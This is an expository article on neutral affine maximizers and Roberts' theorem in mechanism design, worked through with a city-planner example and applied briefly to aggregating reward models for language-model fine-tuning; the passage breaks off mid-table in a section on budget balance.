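# Neutral affine maximizers and the aggregation of values in AI alignment

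## What a neutral affine maximizer is

A neutral affine maximizer is a rule for choosing one option for a group of people who want different things. Each person states how much every option is worth to them. The rule multiplies each person's numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. If they also make payments of a particular form, no one can gain by stating false numbers.

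The rule belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to reach good collective decisions when each person knows something the others don't and may lie about it. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, give typical examples, such as friends choosing a film, firms sharing a supercomputer and a student body booking a musician. The same weighted sum appears, usually under another name, in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, because the people whose wishes a system should follow often disagree.

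### Participants, alternatives and money

A *participant* is a person or group whose values count in the decision. An *alternative* is one of the options from which the rule must choose. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, imagine a city planner who can build an opera house, a public school or a park. Suppose that three residents have a stake in the matter, and that their values, in thousands of dollars, are these:

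| | A (opera house) | B (school) | C (park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is one person's *valuation*, the list of what every alternative is worth to that person. We write vᵢ(a) for participant i's value for alternative a, so v₁(A) = 6. The planner cannot see this table, so she has to ask participants for their valuations, and their answers may be false. A *social choice function* is any rule that selects one alternative based on the stated valuations.

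Rankings would be easier for people to give than amounts, but they don't show how much a person prefers one option to another. In a majority vote, the school would beat both the opera house and the park two to one. Yet person 3 would lose 4 if the city built the school instead of the park, while persons 1 and 2 together would gain only 3. Nisan, in a textbook introduction to mechanism design for computer scientists, describes money as the yardstick for measuring the strength of such preferences.

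Participants can also pay money. Under *quasi-linear utility*, the standard assumption in this literature, a participant's final benefit is the value of the chosen alternative minus the money paid. If the city builds the park and person 3 pays 3, person 3 ends up with 6 − 3 = 3. This implicitly assumes that a dollar matters equally to a person whichever alternative wins and however much that person has already paid, and that nobody minds what the others pay. Nisan grants that this is an assumption, "but a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances".

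### The weighted sum and the bonus

An *affine maximizer* is a social choice function of this form:

f(v) ∈ argmaxₐ [ w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + κ(a) ]

"Argmax" means the alternative, or the tied alternatives, with the largest sum in brackets. The number wᵢ is participant i's weight, which may be zero or positive, and at least one participant's weight must be positive. The number κ(a) (kappa) is a bonus for alternative a, or a handicap if it is negative. Whoever sets up the rule fixes the weights and the bonuses before anyone reports a valuation.

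A *neutral affine maximizer* is the same thing with every bonus set to zero:

f(v) ∈ argmaxₐ [ w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) ]

Only the proportions between the weights matter now. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 give the same winner as weights of 200, 100 and 100.

With equal weights, the rule adds up the values in each column. The opera house gets 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, the school 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 and the park 0 + 4 + 6 = 10, so the park wins. Economists call a rule *efficient* if it always picks the alternative with the highest unweighted sum, so the equal-weight rule is efficient.

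If person 1's weight doubles to 2 and the others stay at 1, the totals become 13 for the opera house, 11 for the school and 10 for the park. The opera house wins, although its unweighted total was the lowest of the three. As person 1's weight rises from 1, the park wins until the weight reaches 1.5, where all three alternatives tie at 10. Above 1.5 the opera house wins, so the school never wins outright.

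The weights can also be set so that one participant has a weight of 1 and everybody else has 0. Nath, in *CS 6001*, a lecture course on game theory and mechanism design, lists this special case as dictatorship. With person 1 as dictator, the totals are person 1's own values, 6, 2 and 0. The class therefore ranges from equal weighting to dictatorship, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either end.

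### Treating alternatives alike and treating people alike

*Neutrality* is equal treatment of the alternatives. It doesn't require equal treatment of people, so a dictatorship can be neutral. If two alternatives swap labels and everyone's values move with the labels, a neutral rule returns the same winner under its new label. Nath and Sandholm's definition also requires the payments to stay the same.

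We can test this by swapping B and C. B now stands for the park, with values 0, 4 and 6, and C for the school, with values 2, 5 and 2. With equal weights and no bonus, the totals for A, B and C are 7, 10 and 9. B wins, so the city still gets its park.

Then add a bonus of 2 for B. On the original table the totals are 7, 11 and 10, and B, the school, wins. After the swap they are 7, 12 and 9, and B wins again, except that B is now the park. The result depended on a letter. (A bonus of the same size for every alternative would do no harm, since it cannot change which total is highest, and one may as well set it to zero.)

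Whether neutrality is desirable depends on the decision. Mishra and Sen think it natural for their city planner, because the residents may care which building goes up while the planner need not have a preference. But a bonus can serve a legitimate purpose. Nisan discusses a government that should build a bridge only if its total value to the citizens exceeds its cost. The cost is a negative bonus on the alternative "build", and Nisan includes it in the sum by treating the government as another player whose valuation everyone knows. For auctions, Mishra and Sen call neutrality "unacceptably restrictive". Each alternative in an auction is a way of dividing up the goods, and a buyer values any alternative that gives them nothing at zero, so the alternatives differ from the start.

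The definition of neutrality has to allow for ties. Suppose everyone gives A and B exactly the same values and the two tie for the highest total. Swapping A and B leaves the reports unchanged, so the rule must pick the same winner as before, but neutrality would require it to pick the other one. No rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy neutrality in this case. Nath and Sandholm therefore require neutrality only where the swap changes the reports. Mishra and Sen instead compare sets of winners. Their "choice set" contains every alternative that would win if all participants raised their value for it by any amount, however small.

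*Anonymity* means that a rule treats participants equally, so the winner stays the same if they exchange reports among themselves. If persons 1 and 3 trade valuations, the totals under equal weights stay at 7, 9 and 10. Under weights of 2, 1 and 1, the winner depends on who holds which valuations, and the trade changes the totals to 8, 11 and 16, so the park wins instead of the opera house.

| Rule | Totals for A, B, C | Winner | Neutral | Anonymous |
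|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 1, 1 | 7, 9, 10 | C | yes | yes |
| Weights 2, 1, 1 | 13, 11, 10 | A | yes | no |
| Weights 1, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | A | yes | no |
| Weights 1, 1, 1 and a bonus of 2 for B | 7, 11, 10 | B | no | yes |

An affine maximizer that is both neutral and anonymous must have equal weights. Neutrality removes the bonuses, so only the weights remain. Suppose participant 1 had a larger weight than participant 2, and that participant 1 values only A, at 1, participant 2 values only B, at 1, and everyone else values everything at 0. Then A's total is w₁ and B's is w₂, so A wins. If the two exchange reports, B's total becomes w₁ and A's becomes w₂, so B wins. Anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same when participants exchange reports, so the weights must be equal. Dividing by their common value leaves the plain sum, so the rule is the efficient one.

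Mishra and Sen prove this without beginning from weights, for values that start at zero, by adapting an argument by the mathematician John Milnor. If a strategyproof rule (one under which nobody gains by lying) is also neutral and anonymous, its comparison of two alternatives stays the same when one alternative's values are shuffled among the people, or when the same amount is subtracted from one person's value for both. For example, the park has values 0, 4 and 6, and an imaginary rival has values 1, 2 and 7, which also sum to 10. Subtracting the smaller number in each position leaves 0, 2, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Sorting gives 0, 0, 2 and 0, 1, 1. Subtracting and sorting again leaves 0, 0, 1 for both, so the rule must treat the two as tied. The same procedure works for any two alternatives with equal sums, so the rule can compare alternatives only by their sums.

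### The payment, and why the truth is then the best report

Suppose the city adds up the reports with equal weights and charges nobody. Person 1, who values the park at 0, can report 10 for the opera house instead of 6. This raises the opera house's total to 11, so the city builds it and person 1 gains 6. Person 3 can respond by reporting 60 for the park. Nisan's simplest example is an item given free to whoever reports the highest value for it, so everyone does best to exaggerate.

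A rule together with its payments is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misstating their valuation, whatever the others say. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Mishra and Sen's starting point, shows that without payments only dictatorships are strategyproof when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may hold any preferences.

Payments remove the incentive to misreport if they make each participant's own benefit rise and fall with the total that the rule maximizes. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out the unweighted version of this scheme between 1961 and 1973, and economists call it the VCG mechanism after them. The weighted version follows with a little algebra.

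Write Oᵢ(a) for the weighted total of everyone other than participant i, that is, the sum of wⱼvⱼ(a) over all the others. The rule then maximizes wᵢvᵢ(a) + Oᵢ(a). Participant i, left alone, wants to maximize vᵢ(a) − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the payment. These two aims coincide if

vᵢ(a) − pᵢ = [ wᵢvᵢ(a) + Oᵢ(a) ] / wᵢ − hᵢ

for some amount hᵢ that participant i cannot influence. The term vᵢ(a) cancels, and what is left is the payment:

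pᵢ = hᵢ − Oᵢ(a) / wᵢ

Any hᵢ will do, as long as it depends only on what the others report. Clarke's choice was the highest total that the others could have had without participant i. With weights, this becomes the largest value of Oᵢ(b) over all alternatives b, divided by wᵢ, and the *weighted VCG payment* is

pᵢ = [ maxᵦ Oᵢ(b) − Oᵢ(a) ] / wᵢ

where the maximum runs over every alternative b and a is the winner. In words, participants pay the weighted loss that their reports impose on the others, divided by their own weight. The payment is never negative, because no alternative can give the others more than their maximum.

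The proof that honesty is best takes four steps.

1. Hold the other participants' reports fixed, whether they are true or not. The amount hᵢ is then a constant, whatever i says.
2. If i reports the truth and the rule picks a, then i's final benefit is [ wᵢvᵢ(a) + Oᵢ(a) ] / wᵢ − hᵢ.
3. If i reports something false and the rule picks b, the true value of b to i is still vᵢ(b). The final benefit is [ wᵢvᵢ(b) + Oᵢ(b) ] / wᵢ − hᵢ.
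4. When i was honest, the rule picked a precisely because no alternative has a larger wᵢvᵢ + Oᵢ. So the lie cannot leave i with more than the truth does.

With equal weights, the park wins. Without person 1, the others would still have chosen the park, so person 1 pays 0. Without person 2, the opera house would have won with a total of 7, while the park gives persons 1 and 3 a total of 6, so person 2 pays 1. Without person 3, the school would have won with a total of 7, while the park gives persons 1 and 2 a total of 4, so person 3 pays 3. The payments total 4, and this money has to leave the group.

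Another way to see the result is as a shop with a price list. Nisan proves that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when two conditions hold. A participant's own report may affect that participant's payment only through the alternative it leads to, so that each alternative has a set price. And the rule must always give the participant the best buy at those prices. These are the three price lists in the example, with the final benefit in brackets:

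| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 (−3) | 3 (−1) | 0 (0) |
| Person 2 | 0 (0) | 3 (2) | 1 (3) |
| Person 3 | 1 (0) | 0 (2) | 3 (3) |

The lists differ because each one depends on the other two people's values, but the park is the best buy on all three. Person 1 could get the opera house chosen by reporting a value of 10 for it, but would then pay 9 for something worth 6 to them.

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the opera house wins, and only person 1 pays. The park would have given the other two a weighted total of 10, and the opera house gives them 1. Person 1 pays their loss of 9 divided by person 1's own weight of 2, which is 4.5, and keeps 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

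The loss of 9 is in weighted units, and each dollar of value to person 1 counts as two of them, so dividing by 2 converts the loss into person 1's dollars. If person 1 had to pay the full 9, the opera house would leave person 1 with −3. Person 1 would then do better to understate the opera house's value, so that the park wins and person 1 pays nothing. Because of the division, a person with a heavier weight pays less for the same loss to others.

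Honesty remains the best policy when an alternative has a bonus. *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi, 2024) gives the general payment, which adds each alternative's bonus to the others' total, as if it came from one more participant with a known valuation. With the bonus of 2 for the school, the school wins, persons 1 and 2 pay 1 each, and person 3 pays nothing. Strategyproofness therefore does not require neutrality, and a rule can have either property without the other. Requiring both narrows the class of rules. Kevin Roberts proved that neutral affine maximizers are the only neutral rules that payments can make strategyproof when there are at least three alternatives and people may hold any valuations.

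Participants with a weight of zero need separate treatment, because their payments cannot be calculated by dividing by their weight. They pay nothing, and their reports do not enter the sum. Nath points out that their reports must not break ties either. With weights of 5, 0 and 6, the opera house and the park tie at 36. Person 2 has no weight but prefers the park, so a badly designed tie-break that used their report could give them a reason to lie. Ties do not cause this problem for participants with positive weight, because the payments leave each of them with the same final benefit under both tied alternatives.

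Strategyproofness means that no one can gain by misreporting alone, but people may still gain by misreporting together. Suppose persons 2 and 3 both report 20 for the park. The park wins, as it would have anyway, but now neither of them is decisive, so each pays nothing. If they had reported honestly, they would have paid 1 and 3. Both had to lie for both to avoid paying, so the example does not contradict the proof.

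The payment also doesn't guarantee that everyone avoids a loss. Kinoshita and colleagues show that nobody ends with a negative benefit if all values are zero or more. But if person 1 valued the park at −0.5, the park would still win, by 9.5 to 9, and person 1 would end with a benefit of −0.5 despite paying nothing.

### The names, and the sign of the payment

Roberts introduced the class in 1979, but Nath and Sen (2015), in *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations*, trace the term "affine maximizer" to a 2002 paper by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

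Mishra and Sen call the version without bonuses a "weighted welfare maximizer". Nath and Sandholm, who build on the 2012 journal version of Mishra and Sen's paper, call the same formula a "neutral affine maximizer".

*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) uses "neutral affine maximizer", or NAM, in a third, narrower sense that requires at least one weight to be zero. It calls a participant with weight zero a *sink* agent. The rule ignores the sink's valuation and gives the sink the money that the others pay. This achieves *budget balance*, which means that all payments among the participants sum to zero. If there are several sinks, the paper's formula gives all the money to one of them. This definition excludes both the equal-weight rule and the rule with weights 2, 1 and 1, because they have no zero weights. The wider definition,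 which allows any non-negative weights that are not all zero, is more useful and includes rules with a sink as a special case.

Papers also differ in their signs. In this report, a positive payment is money the participant hands over, and a bonus is added to the total. Nath and Sandholm do the same. Mishra and Sen count payments as money received, so a participant's benefit is value plus payment, and they subtract κ where others add it. Kinoshita and colleagues also count payments as money received.

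Balcan and colleagues write the payment as the others' total under the winner minus the others' best total, which is never positive. If each person pays this amount, the rule rewards people for the harm they do. Person 1 could force through the opera house and also collect 9. If the amount is instead money each person receives, it is the weighted VCG payment with its sign reversed, and the proof above applies unchanged.

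## Roberts' theorem and why truthful rules maximize a weighted sum

Weighted VCG payments make honesty the best policy under any affine maximizer, as long as participants with zero weight cannot sway ties. In 1979 Kevin Roberts settled the reverse question, whether payments can do the same for any other kind of rule. Call a social choice function *truthful* if some payments make it strategyproof. Roberts' theorem has four conditions:

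- The number of alternatives is finite and at least three.
- Participants may value the alternatives at any real numbers, positive or negative, in any combination.
- Participants can pay or receive money, and their utility is quasi-linear.
- Every alternative wins under at least one set of reports.

If all four conditions hold, every truthful rule is an affine maximizer. If the rule is also neutral, the bonuses are zero, so it is a neutral affine maximizer.

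This leaves the designer very few choices. With three residents and three buildings, a truthful rule is determined, apart from ties, by four numbers: two ratios between weights and two differences between bonuses. If the rule is also neutral, the two ratios are enough. Without the truthfulness requirement, a rule could pick any winner for each table of nine numbers.

Roberts also stated the converse, that every affine maximizer is truthful. In *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012) add the missing condition that if the reports of zero-weight participants break ties, the tie-breaking must itself be truthful.

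### The contrast with voting

Roberts' theorem has nearly the same conditions as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it allows payments. Without payments, only dictatorships are truthful, whereas under Roberts' theorem dictatorship is one extreme of the class of affine maximizers.

Roberts' theorem depends on payments and on an assumption about how people value money. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) asked how far one can relax that assumption. The property they found to matter is that the extra amount a person would pay for one alternative over another doesn't depend on the price of the cheaper one. This may fail for someone short of cash, who might pay 4 more for the park than for the school if the school were free, but only 3 more if the school cost them 5.

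Suppose that participants may have any quasi-linear utility, and add a single type of person whose utility is not quasi-linear. Ma and colleagues prove that a truthful rule must then be a dictatorship, at least if it can select every alternative, never hands out money, and leaves nobody worse off than with their least-liked alternative free of charge. The dictator chooses from a fixed price list, and nobody else has any influence. The freedom that Roberts' theorem allows is therefore fragile, and a designer who wants to use it has to believe that budgets don't limit what participants would pay.

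### From honesty to a ranking of columns

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts' own proof "somewhat 'magical'", and several economists and computer scientists have since found simpler proofs. Mishra and Sen prove the neutral version by turning a question about lying into one about ranking the columns of the valuation table. In the city planner's example, the columns are (6, 0, 1) for the opera house, (2, 5, 2) for the school and (0, 4, 6) for the park, where each number is the value to one resident.

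The starting point is a property that Roberts called *positive association of differences*. If the park wins, and each person then revises their valuations so that the park gains more than every other alternative, the park must still win.

To see why truthfulness requires this, suppose the residents revise their reports one at a time. Person 1's report cannot change the prices person 1 faces, and the park was the best buy at those prices. The new report raises the park's value more than any rival's, so the park is still the best buy and still wins. Person 1's revision may change person 2's prices, but the park is the current winner, so it must be person 2's best buy at the new prices, and the same argument applies. After person 3 revises, all the reports are new and the park still wins.

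Mishra and Sen use this to derive *binary independence*, the property that how two alternatives compare depends only on their own two columns. If the park wins and the school isn't tied with it, no change to the opera house's column can make the school win, though it may make the opera house win.

The proof uses an intermediate table in which each resident gives the opera house the lower of its old and new values. Lowering the values of a third alternative cannot change the order of the other two. So the school cannot win after the change. If it did, the park would have to be ahead of the school in the intermediate table, because it was ahead before the change, and also not ahead, because the school won after the change.

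Binary independence holds for every truthful rule, neutral or not, but a bonus can still make the result depend on which building has which column. Neutrality prevents this, so if one column beats another, it does so whichever buildings the two columns describe.

A neutral truthful rule therefore ranks all possible columns. It can compare any two, because in a table where every alternative has one column or the other, one of them has to win. The ranking is also consistent. If column x beats y and y beats z, then in a table with all three, neither y nor z can win, so x wins and therefore beats z. This step needs at least three alternatives.

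### From the ranking to fixed weights

Mishra and Sen show that the ranking has three properties.

*Weak Pareto* means that a column ranks higher than another if it has a higher number for every participant.

*Invariance* means that adding the same list of numbers to two columns doesn't change their order. If person 1 adds 5 to the value of every building, they would still make the same choice at any prices, so the addition is no reason for the rule to pick a different building.

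*Continuity* means that if every column in a sequence ranks at least as high as x, then so does the column that the sequence approaches. This excludes a ranking in which person 2's values count only when person 1 is indifferent. A truthful rule may break ties in that way, but Mishra and Sen's "choice set" counts both tied alternatives as winners, so the tie-break does not affect the ranking.

Invariance excludes some attractive rules, such as *maximin*, which picks the alternative whose lowest value to anyone is highest. In the city, the lowest values are 0 for the opera house, 2 for the school and 0 for the park, so the school wins. If person 1's valuation changes from 6, 2 and 0 to 11, 8 and 5, the lowest values become 0, 2 and 4, and the park wins.

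No payments can make this rule truthful. In the original case, person 1 prefers the school to the park by 2 and gets the school, so the school can cost person 1 at most 2 more than the park. In the revised case, person 1 prefers the school by 3 and gets the park, so the school must cost at least 3 more. But person 1's prices depend only on the others' reports, which are the same in both cases, so the price difference must be the same too.

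Invariance also keeps the rate of exchange between people constant. Suppose a ranking for two participants ties (2, 0) with (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) to both shows that (4, 0) ties with (2, 1), and adding (0, 1) to both shows that (2, 1) ties with (0, 2). So (4, 0) ties with (0, 2), and two units for participant 1 still offset one unit for participant 2, however much either already has.

In the general proof, Mishra and Sen fix a column z and take the set of all columns that rank at least as high as z. They first show that this set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The main step is to show that it contains the midpoint of any two members.

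Suppose that (8, 1) and (2, 7) both rank at least as high as z, but that their midpoint (5, 4) ranks below z. Then (8, 1) beats (5, 4). Adding (−3, 3) to both columns preserves their ranking by invariance, so (5, 4) beats (2, 7). But (2, 7) ranks at least as high as z, and z beats (5, 4), so (2, 7) must also beat (5, 4), which is a contradiction.

A convex set with z on its edge lies on one side of some flat surface through z. For two participants the surface is a straight line, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = constant, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. If a weight were negative, one could raise everyone's value, but mostly that participant's, and land on the wrong side of the surface, which weak Pareto forbids. Continuity ensures that columns on the surface tie with z. Invariance makes the surfaces through different columns parallel, so the same weights apply everywhere and the winner always has the highest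 weighted sum.

Mishra and Sen note that only the weighted VCG payments make such a rule truthful, though these payments can differ in the amount hᵢ, which may depend on the others' reports.

One can recover Roberts' full theorem by turning any truthful rule into a neutral one. When every valuation is zero, some alternatives win. Each of the others has a handicap, which is the smallest amount by which everyone would have to raise their value for it to join the winners. With equal weights and a bonus of 2 for the school, the school wins when all values are zero. The opera house and the park each have a handicap of ⅔, because either would tie with the school if each of the three residents valued it at ⅔. Raising everyone's reported values by these handicaps before applying the rule gives a neutral rule, which must maximize a weighted sum. Undoing the change puts the bonuses back.

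### The older problem of comparing people

The second half of this proof belongs to an older branch of economics. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no reasonable method can combine people's rankings into a social ranking without making someone a dictator. One way to avoid this is to use numbers for how well off each person would be, rather than rankings alone. Mishra and Sen explain that if such a method satisfies an independence condition like theirs, and treats two options as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then it amounts to ranking lists of utilities. Economists call this result welfarism. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (Hammond, 2020) corrects a version that Roberts published in 1980.

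The rankings that remain possible depend on which comparisons between people make sense. If we can say that one person is worse off than another, maximin is available. If we can compare only gains and losses, moving anyone's zero point must not change the ranking. This invariance condition, together with weak Pareto and continuity, leads to weighted sums. Mishra and Sen credit this step to a 1954 book by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick for the case where values are unbounded.

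In the older theory, invariance is an assumption about what the numbers mean, but Mishra and Sen derive it from truthfulness. Even if person 1 is worse off than person 3, a truthful rule cannot use that fact, because person 1 would make the same choices from a price list either way. So the theorem is not an argument that weighted sums are fair. John Harsanyi gave a separate argument for weighted sums in 1955, based on axioms about choice under risk.

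### What neutrality adds when values have limits

Roberts' condition on valuations is demanding, since it lets a resident value a school at minus a billion dollars. When values have limits, his conclusion can fail. Mishra and Sen give an example that they attribute to Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu, with two participants and three alternatives, a, b and c, all with values strictly between 0 and 1. The rule comes to this:

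- If participant 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, then c wins.
- Otherwise the highest total wins, after a handicap of 1.5 for a.

Suppose participant 1 values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, while participant 2 values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1. The total value is higher for b (1.0 against 0.8), but c wins because participant 1 prefers it by 0.6.

Under the equal-weight rule, participant 1 would pay 0.8 more for c than for b, the amount participant 2 loses if c is chosen over b. Here the extra charge is capped at 0.5, so participant 1 does better with c. Participant 2 cannot change the outcome, so they have no reason to lie.

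This rule is not an affine maximizer. When participant 1's margin for c is below 0.5, one unit of participant 2's value offsets one unit of participant 1's in the choice between b and c. When the margin is above 0.5, no report from participant 2 can offset it. No fixed weights and bonuses produce both patterns.

The trick works because values are limited. After its handicap, alternative a always has a total below 0.5, and the winner's total is above 0.5 whenever the cap on the price matters. In those cases the rule is choosing only between b and c, and many more rules are truthful when there are only two alternatives.

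But the rule is not neutral, since a has a handicap and participant 1 has a special claim on c. Mishra and Sen prove that with at least three alternatives, every neutral truthful rule still maximizes a weighted sum, even if each participant's values have a lower and an upper limit. Their result assumes that the limits are the same for every alternative and that the participant can report any combination of numbers strictly between them.

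Their proof works within such limits because it only swaps two columns or raises one by a small amount, and both can be done within the permitted range. Adding handicaps to everyone's reports might push values outside that range, so their route to the general theorem seems to need unlimited values.

So a designer willing to treat the alternatives alike can drop the most unrealistic condition. But the rule then cannot reflect anything beyond the participants' own values, such as the welfare of future generations, which Carbajal and colleagues mention as something that a bonus might represent.

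### Two alternatives, auctions and other limits

The theorem fails with only two alternatives, even when values are unlimited. *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* (Marchant and Mishra, 2014) gives a counterexample with two participants. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which they prefer a to b, negative if they prefer b. The rule picks a if d₁³ + d₂ is at least zero, and b otherwise.

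If participant 1 prefers a by 2 and participant 2 prefers b by 7, the sum is 8 − 7 = 1 and a wins, although b has the higher total value. If participant 1 prefers a by only 0.5, a preference of 0.2 from participant 2 is enough for b to win. The rate of exchange between the two participants' preferences is no longer constant. The rule is still truthful, because a stronger preference for a can never make a lose, so each participant faces a threshold set by the other and can be charged that amount. Apart from ties, the rule is also neutral, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the sum.

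This rule fails when there is a third alternative. Suppose participant 1 values a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, and participant 2 values them at 0, 2 and 4. Comparing a with b gives 1 − 2, so b wins. Comparing b with c also gives 1 − 2, so c wins. But comparing a with c gives 8 − 4, so a wins, and the three comparisons form a cycle. Marchant and Mishra show that with two alternatives one can recover weighted sums by assuming a form of consistency between comparisons, along with respect for unanimous preferences. With three alternatives, this consistency does not need to be assumed separately.

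Auctions fall outside the theorem for a different reason. A buyer's value for getting nothing is fixed at zero, so it cannot rise or fall as Mishra and Sen's proof requires.

Carbajal and colleagues show how strange a truthful rule can then be. Three buyers each want one unit of a good, and there are three units. Each buyer's price is the sum of the other two buyers' values minus 10, and a buyer gets a unit only if their own value exceeds that price. If each values a unit at 9, the price is 8 and everyone buys. If each values it at 11, the price is 12 and nobody does. All three buyers lose the good when their values rise together, even though none of them could have gained by lying.

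Such rules can also be useful. When there are very many ways to divide the goods, a computer may take too long to find the exact maximum of a weighted sum, and if Roberts' theorem applied, there would be no truthful alternative. *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) places auctions between problems where each participant's information is a single number and problems where valuations have no structure, and treats the value of other truthful rules there as the main open question. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate for two natural problems* (2017) reports that some of these other rules do better than any VCG rule in auctions of many identical items.

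The theorem still holds under some restrictions on participants' values. Carbajal and colleagues consider firms that bid for trading routes and care about which routes their competitors get. Each firm finds at least two of the possible assignments worthless and gives every other one a positive value, and only the firm knows which ones it finds worthless. With at least five assignments, every truthful rule that can select three or more of them is still an affine maximizer. The result depends on whether participants' values can still vary enough to lift any two or three alternatives above the rest.

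The same paper deals with infinitely many alternatives, such as a park of any size up to ten hectares. If residents may report any valuation, one could report a value that rises steadily towards ten hectares and drops to zero at exactly ten. Then there may be no highest total, so the theorem holds only vacuously. Carbajal and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring valuations to be continuous, so that parks of nearly the same size have nearly the same value.

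A decision may also have several parts. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017) consider the case where each participant's total value is the sum of their values for the parts. They show that a truthful rule that respects unanimity must maximize a weighted sum within each part, but it may use different weights in different parts. A city could give parents more weight on schools and dog owners more weight on parks, and people would still have no reason to lie.

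### Language-model policies

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this description to groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company. Each group has a reward function, which assigns a number to every reply, and values a model at the average reward of its replies. The groups pay money and have quasi-linear utility.

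Whether Roberts' theorem applies depends on what the alternatives are. A developer may be choosing one of a few finished models to release, or may be willing to train any policy.

| Condition | Short list of finished models | Any policy |
|---|---|---|
| At least three alternatives | If the list has three | Yes |
| Payments and quasi-linear utility | If participants pay and budgets don't bind | If participants pay and budgets don't bind |
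| Unrestricted valuations | If rewards have no limits and no model is a blend of others | No |
| Neutrality, for the version without bonuses | If the developer favours no model | Not with a penalty for moving away from the original model |

For a short list, then, the theorem can apply in full. But if rewards are limited to between 0 and 1 and two models give the same reply 90 per cent of the time, no one's values for the two models can differ by more than 0.1. Mishra and Sen's neutral theorem doesn't cover this case, because it allows limits on values but requires every combination within those limits to be possible.

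Sun and colleagues further require rewards to be non-negative and scale them so that they sum to 1, or so that the highest is 1. Their training objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty depends on the policy and not on anyone's report, so it acts as a negative bonus and makes the rule a non-neutral affine maximizer.

When any policy is possible, a more basic obstacle stops the proof at its first step. If a model gives reply A half the time and reply B half the time, its value to a participant is the average of the values of a model that always gives A and one that always gives B. When the participant's rewards change, the value of the mixture changes by the average of the two changes, so it can never gain more than both. Positive association of differences applies only to an alternative that gains more than every other one, so it never applies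 to a mixture. Requiring continuous valuations doesn't help, because Carbajal and colleagues' result needs participants to be able to hold many continuous valuations, and those given by average rewards are a very small subset.

A small example shows that the conclusion fails too. Suppose three participants value replies A, B and C as the residents valued the buildings. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, the best policy always gives C, and with weights of 2, 1 and 1, it always gives A. Now suppose the developer trains a model that mixes the two policies equally. Each participant pays the average of their two weighted VCG payments, which comes to 2.25, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. This rule is truthful because participants cannot gain by lying under either policy and its payments. It also treats the replies alike.

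No single set of weights gives this result. The mixture's weighted total is always midway between the totals for A and C, so at best it ties with them. A slight rise in participant 1's value for A would break the tie, but the developer's rule would still mix A and C equally.

A random rule is *universally truthful* if it is a lottery over truthful deterministic rules, so that honesty remains best even for someone who knows how the lottery will turn out. The half-and-half rule can be seen as such a lottery, with a coin choosing between the two sets of weights. A weaker standard, *truthful in expectation*, requires only that honesty be best on average. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) shows that affine maximizers can meet this standard when the alternatives are themselves probability distributions. With the right payments, a developer can therefore choose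 a policy by a weighted sum and expect honest reports.

Nobody has a complete list of the other possibilities. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) states that the problem of describing all truthful random rules with payments "remains open". Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say much the same about rules without payments in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Mixtures also matter without payments. In *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, Chen and Wang (2026) study participants with linear values. They prove that only dictatorship is both truthful and respectful of unanimity when the outcome must lie on the curved boundary of a set, but that averages of the participants' favourite points are truthful once the interior is allowed.

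## Balancing the budget by ignoring one participant

In the city planner's example, the equal-weight rule picks the park and collects 1 from person 2 and 3 from person 3. The planner cannot simply hand this money back. If she returns it in equal shares of 1.33, person 1 can gain by reporting a value of 8 for the opera house instead of 6. The park still wins, by 10 to 9, but the opera house would now win if either person 2 or person 3 were absent, so they pay 3 and 4. The total collected rises from 4 to 7, and person 1's share rises from 1.33 to 2.33.

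If the money leaves the group instead, the residents keep only 6 of the 10 that the park is worth to them. Economists call this "money burning". Nath and Sandholm consider it highly impractical in many settings, such as friends choosing a film, who would need a third party to take their cash.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any valuations, a strategyproof and efficient rule cannot always balance its budget, however it refunds payments. Nath and Sandholm asked what is possible if a rule must be strategyproof and balance its budget but may give up some efficiency.

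### Paying a sink

The budget balances because one participant, the sink, receives what the others pay. The sink has a weight of zero, and the others' VCG payments are calculated as if it did not exist. Its report therefore affects neither the choice nor the payments, so it cannot gain by lying. The others get none of the money back, so their incentives don't change.

Suppose person 2 is the sink. Persons 1 and 3 together value the opera house at 7, the school at 4 and the park at 6, so the city builds the opera house. Person 3 alone would have chosen the park, which they value at 6, but gets the opera house, which they value at 1. Person 1 therefore pays person 2 the difference of 5.

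| Rule | Choice | Payments | Final benefits of persons 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
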